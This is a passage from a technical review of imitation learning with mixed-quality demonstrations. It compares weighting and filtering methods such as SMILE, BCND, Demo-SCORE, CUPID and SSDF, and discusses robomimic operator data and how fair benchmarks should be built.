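SMILE uses techniques from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It adds t steps' worth of Gaussian noise to a demonstrated action and trains a network to predict that noise from the state, the noisy action and t. To judge a demonstration, it takes the action that the learner would choose in each recorded state and finds how many steps of noise removal bring this action closest to the demonstrated one. If the number is zero for the demonstration as a whole, the learner has nothing more to learn from it, and SMILE discards it.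 The filter runs every 2,500 training iterations and always keeps at least ten demonstrations.

On HalfCheetah, a learner with an average return of 2,458 was an estimated 0.3 steps from demonstrations with returns between 0 and 1,000, 2.2 steps from those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 3 steps from those above 4,000. The estimates identified the bad demonstrations but did not separate good ones from excellent ones. On most tasks, SMILE reached the expert's level and did much better than the same method without the filter. It worked even on Hopper and Walker2d, where most of the demonstrations were noisy.

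SMILE thus replaces the assumption about the majority with the assumption that mistakes are noise. The test data fit this assumption because Yuan and colleagues made the bad demonstrations by adding Gaussian noise to an expert's actions. They limit the method to continuous actions because, with a finite set of actions, noise can turn a bad action into a better one.

### Shared habits and rare correct actions

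None of these methods can detect a mistake that everybody makes. Suppose all operators release an object slightly too early because the controls lag. BCND and WGAIL would give the early release high weights because it is common, it would appear in most of RIL-Co's data, and SMILE would detect no noise to remove. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the policy a person wants to convey from the one the person follows. If everyone departs from the intended policy in the same way, the recordings look exactly as they would if the habit were correct, so more recordings would not help and detecting the mistake requires outside information.

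BCND can also fail when the correct action is rare, because good behaviour can dominate a dataset as a whole and still be in the minority where it matters most. Suppose 95% of the actions in a set of driving recordings are right, but in one kind of emergency only 20% of the drivers brake in time and the rest carry on. BCND would reduce braking from 20% to 6% in the second round and to 0.1% in the fifth. The average loss would hardly change, because the emergency makes up a tiny part of the data. Sasaki and Yamashina's theory uses the same error rate ε in every state. They leave varying rates to future work, although they expect them to be more common in practice.

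BCND also gives less total weight to states where people disagree. In the second round, a state's samples have an average weight of 1 if everyone takes the same action there, 0.5 if two actions are equally common, and 0.1 if ten are. People are likely to disagree on difficult decisions, so a network that shares parameters across states would learn least from them. Parekh and colleagues showed that plain BC already favours behaviours in proportion to their frequency, and self-weighting strengthens this bias.

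Self-weighting may have an advantage when skilled people do the same task in different ways. Guo and colleagues found that pooling demonstrations from two good operators made policies worse, whereas BCND would settle on the more common style in each state. But it could also switch between the operators' styles from one state to the next, and no experiment has tested whether it does.

Frequency matters even in methods with labels. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a bad action with a confidence of 0.2 occurs five times as often as a good one with a confidence of 0.8. 2IWIL then gives the bad action more total weight (1.0 versus 0.8). Their PN-GAIL adds a term that treats each pair as a negative example in proportion to 1 − r, where r is the confidence. For actions that the learner rarely takes, the best discriminator output becomes 1 − r, and the reward is 0.22 for the bad action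 and 1.61 for the good one, regardless of how often each occurs.

If the confidences are true probabilities, however, the good policy takes the frequent action 56% of the time, so 2IWIL should favour it. The example shows a fault in 2IWIL only if the scores measure how good an action is rather than how likely it is to have come from a good demonstrator.

### Signals other than frequency

Some recent methods need no human scores and also avoid treating common behaviour as good. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a value model, which estimates how promising a situation is, using retries as supervision. When an operator misses an object and tries again, the second attempt is evidence that the first one failed. The BC weights derived from the value model suppress the local mistake and keep the rest of the demonstration. Retries could reveal even a very common mistake, provided the operator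 notices it.

*TOPReward* (2026) uses a pretrained model's token probabilities to score how far a task has progressed at successive points in a recording, and gives more weight to steps that raise the score. For each of six real tasks, the researchers collected 50 possibly flawed demonstrations and used them to fine-tune a robot policy already trained on 200 hours of public data. The weighted version completed more subtasks than plain BC on all six tasks, with ten trials per task. The scores do not depend on how often an action occurs in the 50 demonstrations, but they are unreliable if the pretrained model cannot recognize progress on the task.

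Other researchers repair bad demonstrations instead of giving them less weight. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that low weights waste the useful information in noisy recordings, so it separates these recordings out and restores them. Wang and Dong's similar purification method adds noise to a poor demonstration to blur its errors, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on optimal demonstrations. On the nut-moving task, BC succeeded in 86% of trials with the purified data, up from 76% with the original data. Their method needs labels, because somebody has to identify the optimal demonstrations first.

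COMPILER, the comparison-based method in *Imitating the Imperfect*, also still uses some supervision. It combines a two-level model of the demonstrators' expertise with a scorer that it refines during trial runs.

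## Test datasets and real human operators

The bad demonstrations in the tests of SMILE contained Gaussian noise, the fault that SMILE is designed to detect. This match is unusually close, but researchers usually build their own mixed-quality data, and each way of building it suits some methods better than others. They also know things about the data that someone working with old recordings would not.

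### Five ways to build a mixed dataset

| How researchers make the data | What separates good from bad | What it favours | What the builders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one learning agent | Time spent in training | Classifiers that recognise the source | The source of each sample and its true return |
| Expert plus random data | Almost everything, including the states visited | Discriminators trained on a small expert set | Which trajectories are the expert's |
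| Replay buffers | Gradual improvement, with no clear boundary | Plain BC if the agent learned fast; methods that use rewards | True rewards, which set the cut-offs |
| Noise added to an expert's actions | Scatter around the right action | Self-weighting and noise removal | The noise level of each demonstration |
| People of different skill | Speed, hesitation and strategy | Policies that remember earlier steps | Each operator's experience |

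Wu et al. and Zhang et al. both used checkpoints, copies of a policy saved partway through training, as their poor demonstrators. Each checkpoint acts in its own consistent way, so a classifier can learn to recognise it, which is all that a true confidence requires. The confidence scores in such tests come from knowledge of the sources or from the true reward. For example, Wang et al. had no confidences to give 2IWIL and IC-GAIL in their tests of purified demonstrations. They used each demonstrator's normalised reward, though a user who had that reward could try reinforcement learning instead.

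Checkpoint data also exist only for tasks that an agent can learn by itself. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced the robomimic datasets in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* and tried to include such data. Their learning algorithm could solve only the two easiest tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can. Even on those tasks, most checkpoints never succeeded and the last few succeeded about 70–80% of the time, so the mixture contained little data of intermediate quality.

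Expert-plus-random data, as in the tests of DWBC, is even easier to separate, because the two sources soon visit different states. The expert set also comes from the same policy as the good data in the pool, whereas a real trusted set may come from a different person with different habits. Data labeled as poor can also be better than its label. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines the "cloned" data for its simulated hand as an even mix of human demonstrations and runs of a policy trained to imitate them. Xu and colleagues used cloned data as the poor part of their hand tests, so some of the "bad" samples were probably human demonstrations.

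A replay buffer stores what an agent did while it was learning. D4RL's "medium-replay" sets cover training until the policy reaches a chosen middling level. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), which still tests on these datasets, puts that level at about a third of the expert's performance. "Full-replay" sets, which Li and colleagues used, cover training until the agent stops improving. Many slightly different policies contribute to a buffer, so the data has little of the two-group structure that methods such as PUBC, with its histogram, are designed to detect.

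Noisy actions scatter around the correct one, so BCND, which favours the most common action, and SMILE, which removes noise, are well suited to recovering it. Human mistakes may not be centred on the correct action.

### Six operators in robomimic

Robomimic's multi-human datasets are the standard source of human demonstrations of known, varying quality. For each single-arm task, six people recorded 50 demonstrations apiece, using a smartphone to steer a simulated arm while they watched a video stream. Mandlekar and colleagues label two of the operators "Better" (experienced), two "Okay" (adequate) and two "Worse" (inexperienced). The groups differ most visibly in speed. On Square, which involves placing a nut on a rod, demonstrations average about 9 seconds for Better operators and about 18 for Worse ones.

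The original study trained two kinds of BC policy on each group. Plain BC uses only the current state, while BC-RNN is a recurrent network that also uses information from recent steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| Okay | 100 | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
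| Better | 100 | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| Worse and Better | 200 | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |
| Okay and Better | 200 | 91 | 100 | 57 | 74 |

Success rises with operator skill in every column, but the effect of adding poor data depends on the policy. On Square, adding 100 Worse demonstrations to 100 Better ones lowered plain BC's success rate from 59% to 47% but raised BC-RNN's from 66% to 73%. A network with memory can probably infer from the last few steps whether it is following a fast operator or a slow one, so it has less need to average them. Testing a weighting method only on plain BC may therefore credit it with solving a problem that does not arise with a better network. BC-RNN still has room to improve, since it reached 84% with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator.

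Human data can also reverse the ranking of methods. BCQ, an offline reinforcement-learning method that learns from success labels, beat plain BC 91% to 65% on checkpoint data for lifting a cube. On the six operators' data, it lost 63% to 86% on Can and 14% to 53% on Square. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found a similar reversal after training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, two of them with human demonstrations. AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations by trained agents, and GAIL's worked best with human ones. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human data. This matters for weighting because CAIL builds on AIRL and 2IWIL builds on GAIL.

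One reason for the difference is that people act on what has just happened as well as on the current state. Fu and colleagues warn that this can bias methods that assume actions depend only on the current state, such as importance weighting. For example, an operator who has just missed the nut may sensibly back away from it, but the same action would be pointless on a first approach. If the recorded state does not include the miss, no single confidence r(s,a) is right for both cases.

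### What a poorer demonstration is worth

Guo and colleagues held the success rate fixed, rather than the number of demonstrations as in the robomimic comparison. On Square, they trained 768 BC-RNN policies on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% from the Worse operators. They ran each policy from the same 100 initial states until it succeeded or 200 seconds had passed. They recorded the time of each success, so they could apply any shorter time limit to the same runs.

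For each kind of set, they plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and fitted parallel lines. The horizontal distance between two lines gives the exchange rate, which is how many times as large one set must be to match the other's success rate. At the 25-second limit, the distance is 0.44 and the exchange rate is e^0.44 = 1.55, so about 62 Worse demonstrations give the same success rate as 40 Better ones.

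| Time limit | Square: size needed by the all-Worse set | Value of one Worse demonstration | Can: size needed by the all-Worse set | Value of one Worse demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 1.55 | 0.65 | 1.88 | 0.53 |
| 40 s | 1.30 | 0.77 | 1.72 | 0.58 |
| 100 s | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| 200 s | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

On Square, slowness explains most of the gap. Extending the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds raised the success rate of policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations from 35% to 52%, but raised the rate for 100 Better demonstrations only from 55% to 57%. With a 200-second limit, the 95% interval for the exchange rate is 0.99 to 1.18, so the two groups may be equally useful. On Can, more time helps much less, and most of the gap comes from runs that still fail.

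Mixed datasets need more demonstrations than the value of their separate parts predicts. The excess for a half-and-half set on Square is 13% and hardly changes between limits of 20 and 200 seconds. On Can it is 9%, with an interval from 1% to 17%. Much of the excess seems to come from combining operators at all. In a further analysis at 40 demonstrations, Guo and colleagues based their predictions on the value of each operator's data when used alone for training. Pooling the two Better operators needed about 40% more demonstrations than predicted, and pooling all four operators in equal shares needed about 51% more. Adding the two unskilled operators therefore increased the excess much less than combining the two skilled ones did.

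### From an exchange rate to a weight

Should each Worse demonstration then get a weight of 1/1.55, or 0.65? It should under one simple model. Suppose every demonstration is an independent, noisy measurement of the same correct behaviour, and a Worse one has 1.55 times the variance of a Better one. The average of 62 Worse demonstrations is then as precise as the average of 40 Better ones, and the best way to combine the two kinds is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. A set with 40 of each, with weight w on the Worse ones, is worth

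(40 + 40w)² / (40 + 40 · 1.55 · w²)

Better demonstrations. This is the formula for effective sample size, adjusted for the larger variance of the Worse data.

| Weight on each Worse demonstration | Value of the set, in Better demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 0 (dropped) | 40.0 |
| 0.65 | 65.8 |
| 1 | 62.7 |
| 1.93 | 50.7 |

The ideal weight improves on equal weights by only 5%, while dropping the Worse demonstrations loses more than a third of the value. If poor demonstrations were just noisier versions of good ones, computing precise weights would help little and hard filtering would be a mistake.

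The last row describes the default in robomimic's training code, which draws short sequences at random from all the recordings. A Worse demonstration lasts 1.93 times as long, so it gets 1.93 times the weight. To see whether this explained the performance drop from mixing, Guo and colleagues retrained the policies with every demonstration drawn equally often. According to the noise model, this should have cut the drop from 30% to 5%. The measured drop went from 15% to 14%, and the experiment was precise enough to detect a reduction of the predicted size, so the result is evidence against the model.

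If the Better operators define the good policy and a classifier can tell the operators apart, the true confidence of nearly every Worse sample is close to 0, so confidence weighting removes the Worse data through the weight r/α. This is correct when good data is unlimited, but wrong with 40 Better demonstrations, because adding 40 Worse ones helped as much as adding 18.4 Better ones. The Bayes' rule identity makes the weighted objective the same as that of training on good demonstrations alone, which are not the best training set here.

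The exchange rate also depends on the time limit and, it seems, on the size of the dataset. At a limit of 100 seconds, the same calculation on the same recordings would give a weight of 0.90 instead of 0.65. The rate seems to grow by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations. Operators within a group also differ widely. Measured against the average Better operator, a demonstration from one Worse operator was worth 0.40 and from the other 0.71, while one from an Okay operator was worth 0.63. These individual values rest on only three training runs each, but they suggest that even an expert's grouping of operators by experience is an unreliable quality score. An exchange rate of 1.55 is a good reason to keep the Worse demonstrations, but weak evidence for the exact weight they should get.

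### Noise as a substitute for people

*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) built mixed-quality data from one expert and a noise generator. In its four simulated tasks, a robot hand operates objects such as a laptop and a faucet. At every step, the noise keeps 98.5% of its previous value and a new random amount is added, so an error lasts for several seconds instead of cancelling out at once. The researchers raised the noise on each task until the expert's success rate fell from near 100% to below 20%. They then replaced a growing share of the clean demonstrations with noisy ones, keeping the total fixed. Every method got worse as the share of noisy data rose, but AWLS kept the highest success rate.

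AWLS gets its weights from a critic, a network that learns from success labels how promising each action is. On average, the critic gave clean steps 2.25 times the weight of noisy ones. For a randomly chosen clean step and noisy step, the clean one scores higher 88% of the time. Tang and colleagues stress that the critic was trained without labels showing which demonstrations were noisy. But in this dataset the success labels provide almost the same information, because nearly all the clean demonstrations succeed and only about 17% of the noisy ones do. Given one clean and one noisy demonstration at random, picking the one that succeeded, and guessing when both did, would identify the clean one about 92% of the time without a critic.

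In a harder test from the same paper, the researchers hand-labelled every faulty step in 70 human demonstrations of inserting a tube and checked whether it fell in the lower half of the critic's scores for that demonstration. This was true of 71% of steps marked for hesitation, 64% for detours and 51% for jerky movements, compared with 50% expected by chance. The critic thus detected some of the hesitation and detours that slow people down, but did only about as well as chance on jerky movements.

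Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their noise does not reproduce hesitation, repeated grasps or indirect paths. Because all the demonstrations come from one expert, the test also leaves out the difficulty of combining people who do the task in different ways, so a method that works by removing noise is not penalized for mixing styles. The noise test is still useful because it isolates one kind of fault at a controlled level, but it is an easy case.

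### What a fair test needs

A fair test varies the share of poor data, because the ranking of the methods can change with it. In Fan and colleagues' tests, DWBC beat plain BC only on the worst pool. The test must also make clear whether poor data replaces good data or is added to it. Guo and colleagues found that on Square, with 100 demonstrations and a 25-second limit, replacing half of the Better demonstrations with Worse ones cut success from 55% to 38%. They also found that adding Worse demonstrations to sets of 12, 16, 32 or 40 Better ones raised success every time, so quoting only one of these results would be misleading.

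At least some of the data should come from people, including several operators at each skill level. The intervals in the study of exchange rates cover random variation in training but not the choice of operators. Four people on two simulated tasks also cannot represent operators in general. Reporting success at several time limits would show whether a method avoids failures or only selects faster demonstrations.

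The most informative baseline is BC on the good subset alone. Robomimic has a small dataset designed for this purpose, Can-Paired, in which one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and one throwing it out of reach. BC-RNN succeeded in 70% of trials when trained on all 200 demonstrations, while 100 good demonstrations of the same task are enough for nearly perfect results. A method could therefore gain almost 30 points by recognising the bad half. BCQ reached only 45%, even though it had the success labels. A method that only matches BC on the good subset has at most found the good data, so it has to do better to show that it can also learn from the rest.

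Another useful control is to shuffle the weights among the samples, which keeps the effective sample size but removes the link between weight and quality. When Tang and colleagues did this on clean demonstrations, success was 62.2% with the real weights and 55.3% with shuffled ones, almost the same as the 55.2% of BC without further training. Competing methods should also run as their designers intended. Wang and colleagues tested BCND without its ensemble of policies to make the comparison with other offline methods fair, although Sasaki and Yamashina had found that the ensemble provided much of the benefit.

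Finally, a test should report how many expert demonstrations, success labels and rankings each method uses, and any share of good data it assumes. It should also report the number of trial runs used to pick the final policy. Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which they found by running every saved checkpoint in simulation. Choosing a checkpoint by its loss on held-out data, or taking the last one, lowered success by 10% to 100%.

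The time spent labeling demonstrations is best compared with the time it would take to record more good ones. On Square, the set of 40 Better and 40 Worse demonstrations was equivalent to 58.4 Better ones. If perfect weights removed all the harm from mixing the two groups, it would be equivalent to 65.8. The gain is about seven Better demonstrations, which would take little more than a minute to record, not counting resets and failed attempts. Scoring 80 demonstrations by hand would almost certainly take longer. Labels make more sense when each demonstration is long or expensive, or when nobody can record any more.

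## Dropping or down-weighting: evidence from robot manipulation

Whether to keep or discard poor demonstrations depends on how badly they would degrade the policy and how much data would remain without them. On Square, the nut-and-rod task, adding demonstrations from unskilled operators to a small skilled set raised success every time. However, several recent methods for robot arms discard up to two thirds of their demonstrations and report large gains.

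Hard filtering and soft weighting can start from the same score q for a demonstration or part of one. Filtering assigns a weight of one to scores above a threshold and zero to the rest, while soft weighting uses q itself or another increasing function of q. If the function is steep enough, soft weighting is almost the same as filtering. For example, raising q to the tenth power turns a score of 0.9 into a weight of 0.35 and a score of 0.5 into 0.001.

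### Bias, variance and noisy scores

Suppose a policy has to learn a single number, such as the height at which to close a gripper. Good demonstrations vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 1. Bad ones vary just as much around a value that is off by b. The policy learns the weighted mean, and its expected squared error is

error = (share of the weight on bad demonstrations × b)² + 1/ESS

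The first term is the bias, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. The second is the variance, which grows as the effective sample size (ESS) falls.

Now take 200 demonstrations, only 20 of them good, and a classifier that gives each one a score of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1.

| Score | Good demonstrations | Bad demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 135 |

The scores are informative, since 70% of the good demonstrations get the top score and only 5% of the bad ones do. But there are so many bad demonstrations that they still get 73% of the weight when w = q. Keeping only the demonstrations with the top score lowers this to 39%, but also reduces the effective sample size from 99 to 23. The next table gives the errors for both methods, along with those for a dataset of 180 good and 20 bad demonstrations scored by the same classifier.

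| Dataset | Equal weights | Soft weights (w = q) | Filter (keep 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good, 180 bad, b = 1 | 0.815 | 0.540 | 0.197 |
| 20 good, 180 bad, b = 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| 180 good, 20 bad, b = 1 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The filter does clearly better when much of the data is bad and the bad data is badly wrong. When the bad data is only slightly wrong, the filter does worse than using no scores. In the 20-to-180 dataset, filtering is better when b exceeds about 0.3. Larger datasets favour filtering because adding demonstrations reduces the variance but not the bias. With ten times as many demonstrations, the variance shrinks tenfold and the threshold for b falls to about 0.09.

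Converting the scores to true probabilities would not fix soft weighting here. Of the 23 demonstrations with the top score, 14 are good, so their true confidence is 0.61. For the other two scores, it is 0.10 and 0.015. Weighting by these values still leaves 55% of the weight on bad demonstrations. The Bayes' rule identity requires the confidence of each state-action pair, not a probability that depends only on a noisy score.

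Leftover weight can also do harm without averaging. Many robot policies can now represent several ways of doing a task separately. If a bad strategy keeps 20% of the weight in such a policy, the robot will try it in about a fifth of its attempts.

### Demo-SCORE: letting the robot's own failures choose

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start from this problem. All their demonstrations succeed, but some use a strategy that a robot cannot repeat reliably, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. People find these hard to spot, so the method, Demo-SCORE, finds them by running a policy:

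1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run several checkpoints of it on the task, and label each run a success or a failure.
3. For every checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier to predict from a single state whether its run succeeded. Keep the classifier that does best on the last checkpoint's runs.
4. Average the classifier's output over each demonstration, drop those below a threshold, and train a new policy on the rest.

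The threshold is the classifier's average output over the runs it trained on, so nobody has to guess what share of the data is good. If the classifier is well calibrated, this average is roughly the share of recorded steps that belong to successful runs, so a better first policy leads to a higher threshold.

One simulated test used Square with demonstrations by a skilled person and by two scripts. One script grasps the nut at the middle of a side, the other across a corner. Averaged over six mixtures of these sources, the success rates were:

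| Method | Success on Square |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 79.9% |
| Demonstrations weighted inversely to the policy's loss on them | 79.2% |
| All demonstrations plus the policy's own successful runs | 88.2% |
| Demo-SCORE without the check on a separate checkpoint | 88.5% |
| Demo-SCORE | 94.4% |

Depending on the mixture, the filter removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations. The second row is a soft weighting of the same data, but its failure is evidence against the score more than against soft weighting, because the strategies that the policy fit poorly were not the unreliable ones. The check on a separate checkpoint matters because a classifier can learn peculiarities of one policy's runs that the human demonstrations do not share. Success was still 92.0% with only 80 runs, 10 from each training checkpoint and 50 from the last.

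Chen and colleagues also tested Demo-SCORE on ALOHA, a real robot with two arms. On four pick-and-place tasks, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points over 30 trials per policy. When the robot had to pick up a strawberry, the filter mostly removed demonstrations that approached from above. On a long task of filling a cup with jellybeans, the first policy never completed the whole task, so the researchers trained the classifier on the share of subtasks completed. Full success then rose to 20%.

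The simulated data suits a filter unusually well, because each script repeats one distinct strategy and the classifier only has to recognise it. The method also assumes that the first policy tries every strategy in the data and succeeds at least sometimes. Filtering narrows the range of states the data covers, so Chen and colleagues recommend it for the last stage of training, not for pre-training on broad data.

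### Influence on success, and where other scores mislead

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID against Demo-SCORE and others in settings where the clues are less obvious. CUPID breaks down the effect of a demonstration's weight on the policy's expected return into effects on single actions:

influence of a demonstration = mean over trial runs of R · (summed influence of its steps on the run's actions)/H

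R is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and H is the number of steps. A demonstration therefore scores low if it made the policy more likely to do what it did in failed runs. Although this score is a derivative with respect to a weight, CUPID uses it to filter demonstrations. Filtering needs fewer trial runs because the demonstrations only have to be ranked roughly correctly. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on two robomimic tasks, and after 50 to 100 on the harder Transport task.

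In one real-robot test, an arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and one third picked it up and placed it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and a policy trained on all the demonstrations failed every time. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successes to compare with the failures. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the policy trained on its selection succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

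In a second test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, the horizontal pull mostly occurred against a white background, so the policy partly learned to react to the background. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84% by removing the misleading examples. Demo-SCORE appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present but did not cause them.

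The third method in these tests, DemInf, uses no trial runs. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score a demonstration by how much it adds to the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A), the entropy of the actions, measures how varied they are overall, and H(A|S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. A demonstration scores well if its actions are varied but predictable from the state. The second term works much like self-weighting and has the same weakness. In the bin test, picking and placing was the more variable strategy, so DemInf scored it as poor quality, and the resulting policy kept sliding.

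DemInf scores every step, but Hejna and colleagues filter only whole demonstrations. Even in skilled operators' demonstrations on Square, the score is lowest between steps 50 and 75, while the gripper closes on the nut, because the exact moment of closing is hard to predict. A filter on single steps would therefore delete the grasp. Demo-SCORE's scores have less of this problem. On Square, dropping short chunks gave 93.4% success, compared with 94.4% for dropping whole demonstrations.

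### Datasets where every demonstration counts

The two groups disagree about the human data for Square. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Hejna and colleagues found that filtering with DemInf worked better than training on all the data, though none of the other methods they tried did. This may be because Agia and colleagues used a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of actions by removing noise, while Hejna and colleagues trained a simpler network with plain BC. Mandlekar and colleagues also found that results on this task depended on the policy, since poor demonstrations hurt plain BC but helped a network with memory.

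The benefit also varied greatly between tasks, even with the same policy. On Lift, where the robot only has to raise a cube, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result. On Transport, which needs two arms, policies trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations did better than the published diffusion policy. Agia and colleagues suggest that poor data does the most harm in tasks that demand precision. They leave open how many demonstrations to remove, a number that CUPID requires as an input.

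On the robomimic tasks, policies trained on CUPID's selections matched or beat those trained on DemInf's, even though DemInf selected the demonstrations with the highest human-labelled quality. Choosing demonstrations by those labels could therefore have produced a worse policy than choosing them with CUPID.

Poor demonstrations can also be useful for their images. Hejna and colleagues recorded demonstrations of two tasks on a real robot arm, with a deliberate mistake in half of them. On the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the best half, while training on a random half worked far worse. They suspect that the policy needed the extra images to train its vision, even though the accompanying actions were poor. With 15 trials per policy, the small difference could be due to chance.

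### Filtering first, then weighting

A scheme that both drops and down-weights segments gives the most direct comparison of the two choices, since it varies the threshold while the scores stay the same. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents SSDF, a method for recovering the useful parts of failed attempts. A robot that fails to open a cabinet may still have grasped the handle correctly. SSDF first trains a transformer on all the recordings to fill in masked images, robot states and actions. It then uses the learned features to compare each imperfect segment with every expert segment. The distance to the closest match, rescaled to between 0 and 1, becomes the quality score. Segments scoring above 0.9 enter the training set, each weighted by its score.

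On a block-stacking task, the researchers had 300 expert trajectories and 900 imperfect ones from agents with success rates of 0%, 60% and 86%. They varied only the threshold:

| Threshold | Imperfect segments kept | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (soft weights only) | 180,000 | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 57,000 | 21.6% |
| 0.7 | 35,000 | 43.8% |
| 0.8 | 16,000 | 66.4% |
| 0.9 | 8,800 | 88.0% |
| 0.95 | 3,200 | 84.4% |
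| 0.99 | 300 | 83.6% |
| No imperfect segments after pre-training | 0 | 84.0% |

Soft weights alone worked much worse here than ignoring the imperfect data. This is because, without a threshold, the 8,800 best segments hold less than a quarter of the weight given to the imperfect data. With the threshold at 0.9, all the remaining weights lie between 0.9 and 1, so they hardly differ, and SSDF is in practice a hard filter.

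The size of the fall is still puzzling. The loss on the imperfect data is multiplied by 0.1, so the expert data should dominate wherever the two overlap. The damage may come from states the experts never visited, where the policy could only imitate the failing agents. The scores also varied little, and a steeper function of them would have acted more like the threshold. The table is therefore evidence from one task against using raw similarity scores as weights, but it does not rule out soft weights in general.

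Across five simulated tasks, SSDF succeeded in 56% of trials on average, compared with 51% when the imperfect data was used only for pre-training, 49% for BC on the expert data, 50% for ISW-BC and 28% for DWBC. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute DWBC's poor weights to its discriminator having to work from camera images. On a real arm, with 30 successful and 70 failed demonstrations per task, adding SSDF's selection raised average success from 39% to 45%.

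They also varied the skill of the agent that produced the imperfect data, and found that medium-quality data helped least. Their explanation is that very poor data enriches the pre-training and is then filtered out, while good data passes the filter and improves the policy directly. Medium-quality data does neither well. This is consistent with the pen-in-cup result and suggests training perception on all the data while filtering only what the policy imitates.

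### Soft weights inside a demonstration

A filter on whole demonstrations has a cost when one recording contains both a mistake and a good recovery from it. *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, the work that learns a value model from operators' retries, handles this with a weight for each short chunk of actions. Let V be the value model's estimate of how far the task has advanced, and r its change over the chunk. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of r over the dataset, the weight is

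w = (r − (μ − 2σ))/(4σ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

A chunk with average progress gets a weight of 0.5. Only chunks at least two standard deviations below the mean get a weight of zero and are dropped. If progress follows a bell curve, that is about 2% of chunks, and the rest keep some weight.

The researchers tested it on four tasks with a real arm, running 20 trials per task. They annotated 30 trajectories for each task to train the value model, which then scored a separate set of 80 or 200. The comparison method applies the same formula to a value model that learns only from progress towards success, without the retries.

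| Task | BC, equal weights | Weights from progress | Weights from progress and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* tested the weights on trajectories that the value models had not seen, with the bad actions marked by hand. These actions got a mean weight of 0.54 with the progress-based model and 0.11 with the retries. The training loss divides by the sum of the weights, so a chunk's weight matters only relative to the average, which is 0.5. The progress-based model therefore did not suppress the bad actions, although the paper presents both figures as reductions from the weight of 1 in ordinary BC. With the retries, a bad action got about a fifth of the average weight. The progress-based weights still raised average success from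 41% to 63%, presumably by favouring chunks that advance the task over idle or hesitant ones.

Soft weights therefore worked well here, where the scores separate good and bad actions sharply. The tests don't show whether they worked better than a filter, because no version drops the low-scoring chunks outright.

### Judging an action by where it leads

SSDF, DWBC and ISW-BC all favour data that resembles an expert's, a criterion that *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* rejects as too narrow. Suppose a car in the data slides onto the verge and steers back onto the road. The expert was never on the verge, so a discriminator trained on state-action pairs gives the manoeuvre a low score, even though a policy needs to learn it to recover from mistakes. No threshold or weighting function can fix this, because the score itself is wrong.

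The paper's method, ILID, looks at the states that follow an action. It trains a discriminator on states alone, searches the pool for states that the expert also visits, and selects the K steps that led up to each of them. The policy then learns from two sources:

- all the data, with the density-ratio weights of ISW-BC;
- the selected steps, with a weight of 1 in states the expert never visits and 0 in states the expert does visit.

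The zero in the second source prevents a conflict when a selected step starts in an expert state but takes a different action from the expert's. In that case, the expert's action should count. ILID therefore uses soft weighting for what the expert did and hard filtering for everything else.

The accompanying theorem covers tasks in which actions have certain outcomes. Suppose the pool contains N_S steps that lead from a starting state to the beginning of one of the N_E expert trajectories. For a policy that takes these steps and then follows the expert, the imitation gap is at most

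|S| · H/(e · (N_E + N_S)) + (δ + 1) · √(|S|/(e · N_E))

where e is 2.718 and δ is the largest difference between the expert's returns from two starting states. BC on the expert data alone has a gap of the order of |S| · H/N_E in this setting. With a large pool the first term vanishes, and the length of the task, H, no longer appears in the second. However, δ can itself grow with H, so the advantage on long tasks is only certain if the expert does about equally well from everywhere.

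The main experiments used 1 to 25 expert trajectories and 1,000 low-quality ones. The table shows the average published score for each group of tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

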